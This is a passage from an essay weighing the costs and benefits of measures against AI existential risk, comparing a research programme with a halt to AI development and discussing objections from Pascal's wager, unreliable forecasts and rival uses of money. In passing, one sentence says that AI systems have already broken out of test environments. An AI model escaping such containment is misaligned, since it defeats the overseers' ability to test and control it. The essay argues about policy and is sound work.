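He considers several ways to improve Cowen's argument. One is to start from how often similar things have wiped out humanity. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has done so, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has appeared and its predecessor has died out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about AI, which Cowen did not give.

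Another way to reach a low estimate of the danger is to list a hundred possible futures and give extinction one chance in a hundred. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, but thinking of additional harmless reasons for their visit would not make it safer.

Alexander's own rule has a similar flaw. He says a statement we know nothing about deserves a probability of 50%. But someone could be equally ignorant about whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little, and those three outcomes can't all have a 50% chance. His estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing extinction comes from thinking about the question, not from this rule. Ignorance alone therefore supports neither a low nor a high estimate. It does make it hard to insist that the risk is below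 one in a million, and someone would need that much confidence to reject every precaution.

Cowen's point works better against drastic measures. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can foresee what halting it would do either.

### How likely must the catastrophe be?

The case for a particular measure depends on its cost and on how much it would help. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and *C* its cost. The measure reduces the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

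*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and each life is valued at $1 million, *L* is $8,000 trillion. The table compares two imaginary measures. Its last column uses the sceptics' median forecast of 0.12% from the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Expected benefit at 0.12% |
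|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $10 billion | 1% | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) | $96 billion |
| Halt to AI development | $10 trillion | 10% | 1.25% (1 in 80) | $960 billion |

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.12%, the research programme is worth nearly ten times its cost, while the halt is worth less than a tenth of its cost. A person can therefore think such a catastrophe extremely unlikely and consistently support the research but oppose the halt. At the worried group's estimate of 20%, the halt would be worth 16 times its cost.

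In the opening example, the most reassuring version of doubt about deep learning lowered the risk from 8.2% to 4.6%. Either figure is high enough to justify both the halt and the research programme. Doubt would have to reduce the 8.2% by a factor of more than six before the halt was no longer justified, and by a factor of more than 650 before the programme was no longer justified. Someone certain that nobody will build AGI by 2040 would still face the example's 1% risk from weaker AI. That is too low to justify the halt but high enough to justify the programme, provided the programme would also remove 1% of the risk from AI that is not general.

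Both thresholds depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses about $10 million, the figure common among American policymakers. At that value both thresholds fall tenfold, and the threshold for the halt drops to 0.125%, barely above the sceptics' forecast. A small change in the other assumptions could make the halt worthwhile even for them. The research programme is easily worthwhile at either value.

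Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending up to 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In his model, most combinations of assumptions justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even when giving no weight to future generations.

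Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, which shows that a society will bear large costs to avoid death on that scale. But the virus was already killing people, and some of the lost output came from people staying home by choice. It would be much harder to get a country to pay as much for protection against a danger that experts still dispute.

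### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics often say that arguments like this repeat the mistake in Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because believers could gain an eternity in heaven and risk only some earthly pleasures. Since the reward is infinite, he reasoned, even a tiny chance that God exists is enough to justify belief.

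*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes two problems with Pascal's argument for believing in God. Many religions promise heaven to their own followers and hell to everyone else, and there could even be a god who punishes belief. People also reason badly about infinities and very small probabilities.

Pascal's mugging is a version of Pascal's wager with a finite reward. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a vast number of lives in return. You are almost certain he is lying, so he names a larger number. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains why this works on someone who simply multiplies probabilities by benefits. A promise that is 10^100 times bigger is harder to believe, but not 10^100 times harder, so if the number is large enough, multiplying favors handing over the wallet.

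Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies Pascal's reasoning to AI but first requires a risk to be plausible. That condition could exclude the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. It then treats any plausible risk as an infinite expected loss, which outweighs every finite benefit. This repeats Pascal's mistake, because a plausible risk of 1 in 1,000 would then justify the same sacrifices as one of 1 in 2. The argument would also give no way to choose between reducing the risk from AI and reducing the risk of nuclear war.

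The threshold formula avoids this problem because *L* is finite and counts only people now alive. The research programme fails the formula's test if the risk is below 1 in 8,000. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people who have learned to think in numbers can cope with probabilities of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but not with 1 in a billion. Bengio adds in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave AI a 5% chance of causing harm on the scale of extinction, which is far above the tiny probabilities in a Pascal's wager.

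However, the chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe is *p* × *r*, which is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. At 0.12%, it is about 1 in 83,000. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, lists proposed thresholds below which people may ignore a probability. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about 1 in 2,000 trillion. At 0.12%, the programme just passes Condorcet's threshold, the strictest of the three. At 0.0125%, its chance falls to 1 in 800,000 and it passes only the other two.

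It would be odd to ignore such chances altogether in ordinary life. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that cycling 35 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, yet nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet. They also suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. With the values used above, that chance would be worth $80 billion.

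Thorstad's main complaint is that such figures often come without evidence. He says people give a bold claim a probability of 1%, which sounds modest, and then argue from the size of the stakes. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. That would be terrible, but 1% is too high a probability for it. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, since only one of them can come true.

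He is mainly criticising calculations that assume trillions of future people and a humanity that becomes almost perfectly safe after a few dangerous centuries. The argument from 8 billion living people depends on neither assumption. It does require evidence for *p*, and there is far more of it in the case of AI than in the case of the carols. Some of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI, and their systems have already broken out of test environments. This is enough to take the question seriously, though it doesn't establish that the risk is 1% or even 0.1%.

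So these objections succeed against anyone who says the stakes are so high that the probability doesn't matter, but not against someone who sets a threshold and gives reasons for thinking the risk is above it.

### Can risk estimates guide policy?

Those reasons would have to be good, and in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that anyone has good ones. They describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

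They illustrate this with estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The six figures vary enormously, but five are high enough to justify the research programme, while only two are high enough to justify the halt. Governments could therefore fund the research without settling who was right, but they would have to settle that before halting AI development.

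Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record wouldn't show which estimate is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing that the first was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another, because their forecasts differ only for events with a probability below 1%.

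They suspect that the existing estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and forecasters have a reason to avoid very low figures. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, but hardly penalises a forecaster who said 1% when the true probability was one in a million. This argument weakens the case for even cheap measures, since the research programme is worthwhile at 1% but a waste of money at one in a million.

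But low estimates can be just as unreliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a forecast based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That forecast would describe today's systems, though, and people are worried about future ones.

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, takes up Toby Ord and colleagues' point that when someone argues that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much bigger than the probability it gives for the disaster. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, you are 99% sure of it, and you would put the risk at 10% if it failed. Your overall estimate should be about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. A risk of that size is enough to support the research programme but not the halt.

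Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends a similar approach when nobody knows the probabilities. He suggests averaging a range of estimates, perhaps from a poll of experts. If half the experts say 0.01% and half say 10%, the average is about 5%. A few confident optimists can hardly lower this figure, but it depends almost entirely on the estimates of the most worried people. Averaging therefore doesn't correct the upward bias that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

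*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical estimates of risk. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is already making an estimate, and people interpret such words very differently. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. In December 2021 the site's forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February.

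That is a good argument for forecasting, but it concerned a familiar kind of event that was weeks away. Another example in the reply unintentionally shows how hard it is to estimate very small probabilities. It imagines someone who puts the existential risk at one in a million and the chance of a big AI cyberattack at 1%, but who would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those estimates conflict, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The figures deserve little trust, but they let a reader find the mistake, which would be impossible if the person had only said "very unlikely".

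Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts in research or private decisions, but they think a government needs a better justification for restricting people's freedom, because reasonable citizens can reject the estimates. Bengio agrees that surveys of experts are not enough to determine policy. But he argues that because the stakes are so high, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about.

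The two demands conflict less if the evidence required depends on the measure. A government should need much stronger evidence to ban a technology than to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do more good than harm even if the existential risk were negligible, such as the work on resilience they recommended later. If a measure brings other benefits worth *B*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *B*) / (*rL*). For example, if the research programme also made ordinary AI products more reliable, and this was worth $9 billion, the risk would have to exceed only 1 in 80,000. If it was worth $10 billion, the programme would pay for itself even if there were no risk.

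Even a very relaxed view may justify some preparation. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times the figure they would call techno-optimism. Their figure would be about 0.015%, which is still slightly above the threshold for the research programme.

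### Precautions that do harm

In step 3 of the argument, the only loss from unnecessary preparation is money. That is roughly true of research grants, but a halt to AI development would also delay AI's potential benefits. Suppose a halt postponed medical advances by ten years, and those advances would have saved a million lives a year. At $1 million per life, the deaths would add $10 trillion to the cost of the halt, doubling it and raising the halt's threshold to 2.5%.

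Bengio accepts that slowing down has such drawbacks, but would rather find a cure for cancer a little later than gamble with everyone's life and freedom. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. The halt in the example would still do twice as much good as harm if the risk were 5%, but more harm than good if it were 1%.

Someone who thinks LLMs will soon reach their limits should expect a halt to prevent fewer disasters, but also to delay fewer cures. If this doubt halves both the risk and the harm from delay, the case for the halt is as strong as before. But a halt to LLM development might do little about the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, in which case *r* would fall too. Doubters can therefore object that a halt aimed at LLMs would stop the wrong technology, which is a better objection than claiming that AI is harmless.

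Some precautions could increase the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, suggest that safety work might allow AI systems to become more powerful before they fail, so that the failure does more damage. Similarly, a rope that eventually breaks can let a climber get higher and so fall further. If safety work halved the chance of failure but made a failure ten times as harmful, the expected harm would rise fivefold. This is a serious objection to methods that only postpone failure, but a much weaker one to emergency planning, which limits the damage of a failure.

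Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that this claim is uncertain too. If nobody can reliably estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Their partial answer is that people who want to limit others' freedom should have to prove their case first. That is a good reason not to impose restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions would increase the risk.

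### Rival uses of money and attention

A measure can be worth its cost and still be a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. At a risk of 0.12%, the research programme would save an expected 96,000 lives for its $10 billion. If a malaria charity could save a life for every $5,000, the same sum would save 2 million. The programme would save as many lives as the charity at a risk of 2.5%, and more if the risk were higher. So the sceptics have good reason to think the programme is better than doing nothing, but not that it is better than giving the money to the charity.

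The comparison is a little unfair to the programme, since no charity could spend an extra $10 billion as efficiently as its first million. Governments also rarely choose between the two, and spend heavily on things that save fewer lives than either. But the comparison shows why someone who accepts every step of the argument might still give their own money to something else.

fergusq also argues that AI risk is not neglected, since companies, universities and several governments already work on it. This matters because *r* should measure what extra money would achieve. If the first $10 billion has already paid for the most promising research, the next $10 billion will remove less of the risk. But much of that work makes AI useful to customers and might do nothing about the worst dangers, so the total amount that people spend on "AI safety" is a poor guide to what remains undone.

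Attention is also scarce. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that talk of existential risk distracts people from harms they can already observe, and that they should dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence. Bengio replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of the fight against child labour. He thinks people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones should be allies, since both want public oversight of AI. He is right about rules that serve both purposes, such as compulsory accident reporting, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill this year would still have to choose when the two purposes called for different rules.

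### Does preparation work?

The most damaging objection is that preparation might achieve nothing. fergusq shares LeCun's doubt about studying the safety of AI that nobody has designed yet, and adds that most of what people call AI safety research has no measurable effect on the danger. Some early work would probably carry over to new kinds of AI, but nobody has measured how much of the risk it removes, so the 1% in the example is as much a guess as any estimate of doom.

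| Share of risk that $10 billion removes | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0125% |
| 0.1% | 0.125% |
| 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Nothing | Never |

If the programme removes only a tenth as much of the risk as in the first example, it narrowly fails to be worthwhile at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. If it removes a hundredth as much, it is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough to justify the halt too. High stakes don't help with this problem, because a programme that removes no risk is worthless however much there is to lose.

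Uncertainty about *r* is still no reason to assume that it is zero. A programme with a 90% chance of failing completely and a 10% chance of removing a tenth of the risk has an expected *r* of 1%, as in the original example. Someone unsure whether research can help could also start with a little funding and add more if the research produced results. A brief or partial halt, by contrast, might achieve nothing, since developers elsewhere could carry on.

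### Several objections at once

Thorstad points out that objections that fail separately can succeed together, because each one divides the expected benefit again. The table starts with the 8.2% risk from the opening example and adds one objection per row. Each figure is the expected benefit per dollar of cost, so a measure is worthwhile if its figure is above 1.

| Objection added | Research programme | Halt |
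|---|---|---|
| None | 656 | 6.6 |
| Doubt about deep learning lowers the risk to 4.6% | 368 | 3.7 |
| The measure works only a tenth as well | 37 | 0.4 |
| The estimate of the risk is ten times too high | 3.7 | 0.04 |
| The money could do five times as much good elsewhere | 0.7 | 0.007 |

The second objection is enough to rule out the halt, but only the fourth rules out the research programme. Unreliable estimates, lost benefits and limits on freedom are therefore mainly objections to expensive measures. A cheap measure can also be rejected because the money has rival uses, but only if one of those uses is better. To reject all preparation, someone would have to show either that no measure reduces the risk or that the risk is already tiny.

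Doubt about deep learning does neither, and it makes the smallest difference of the four objections in the table. Even its most reassuring version reduces the expected benefit by less than half.
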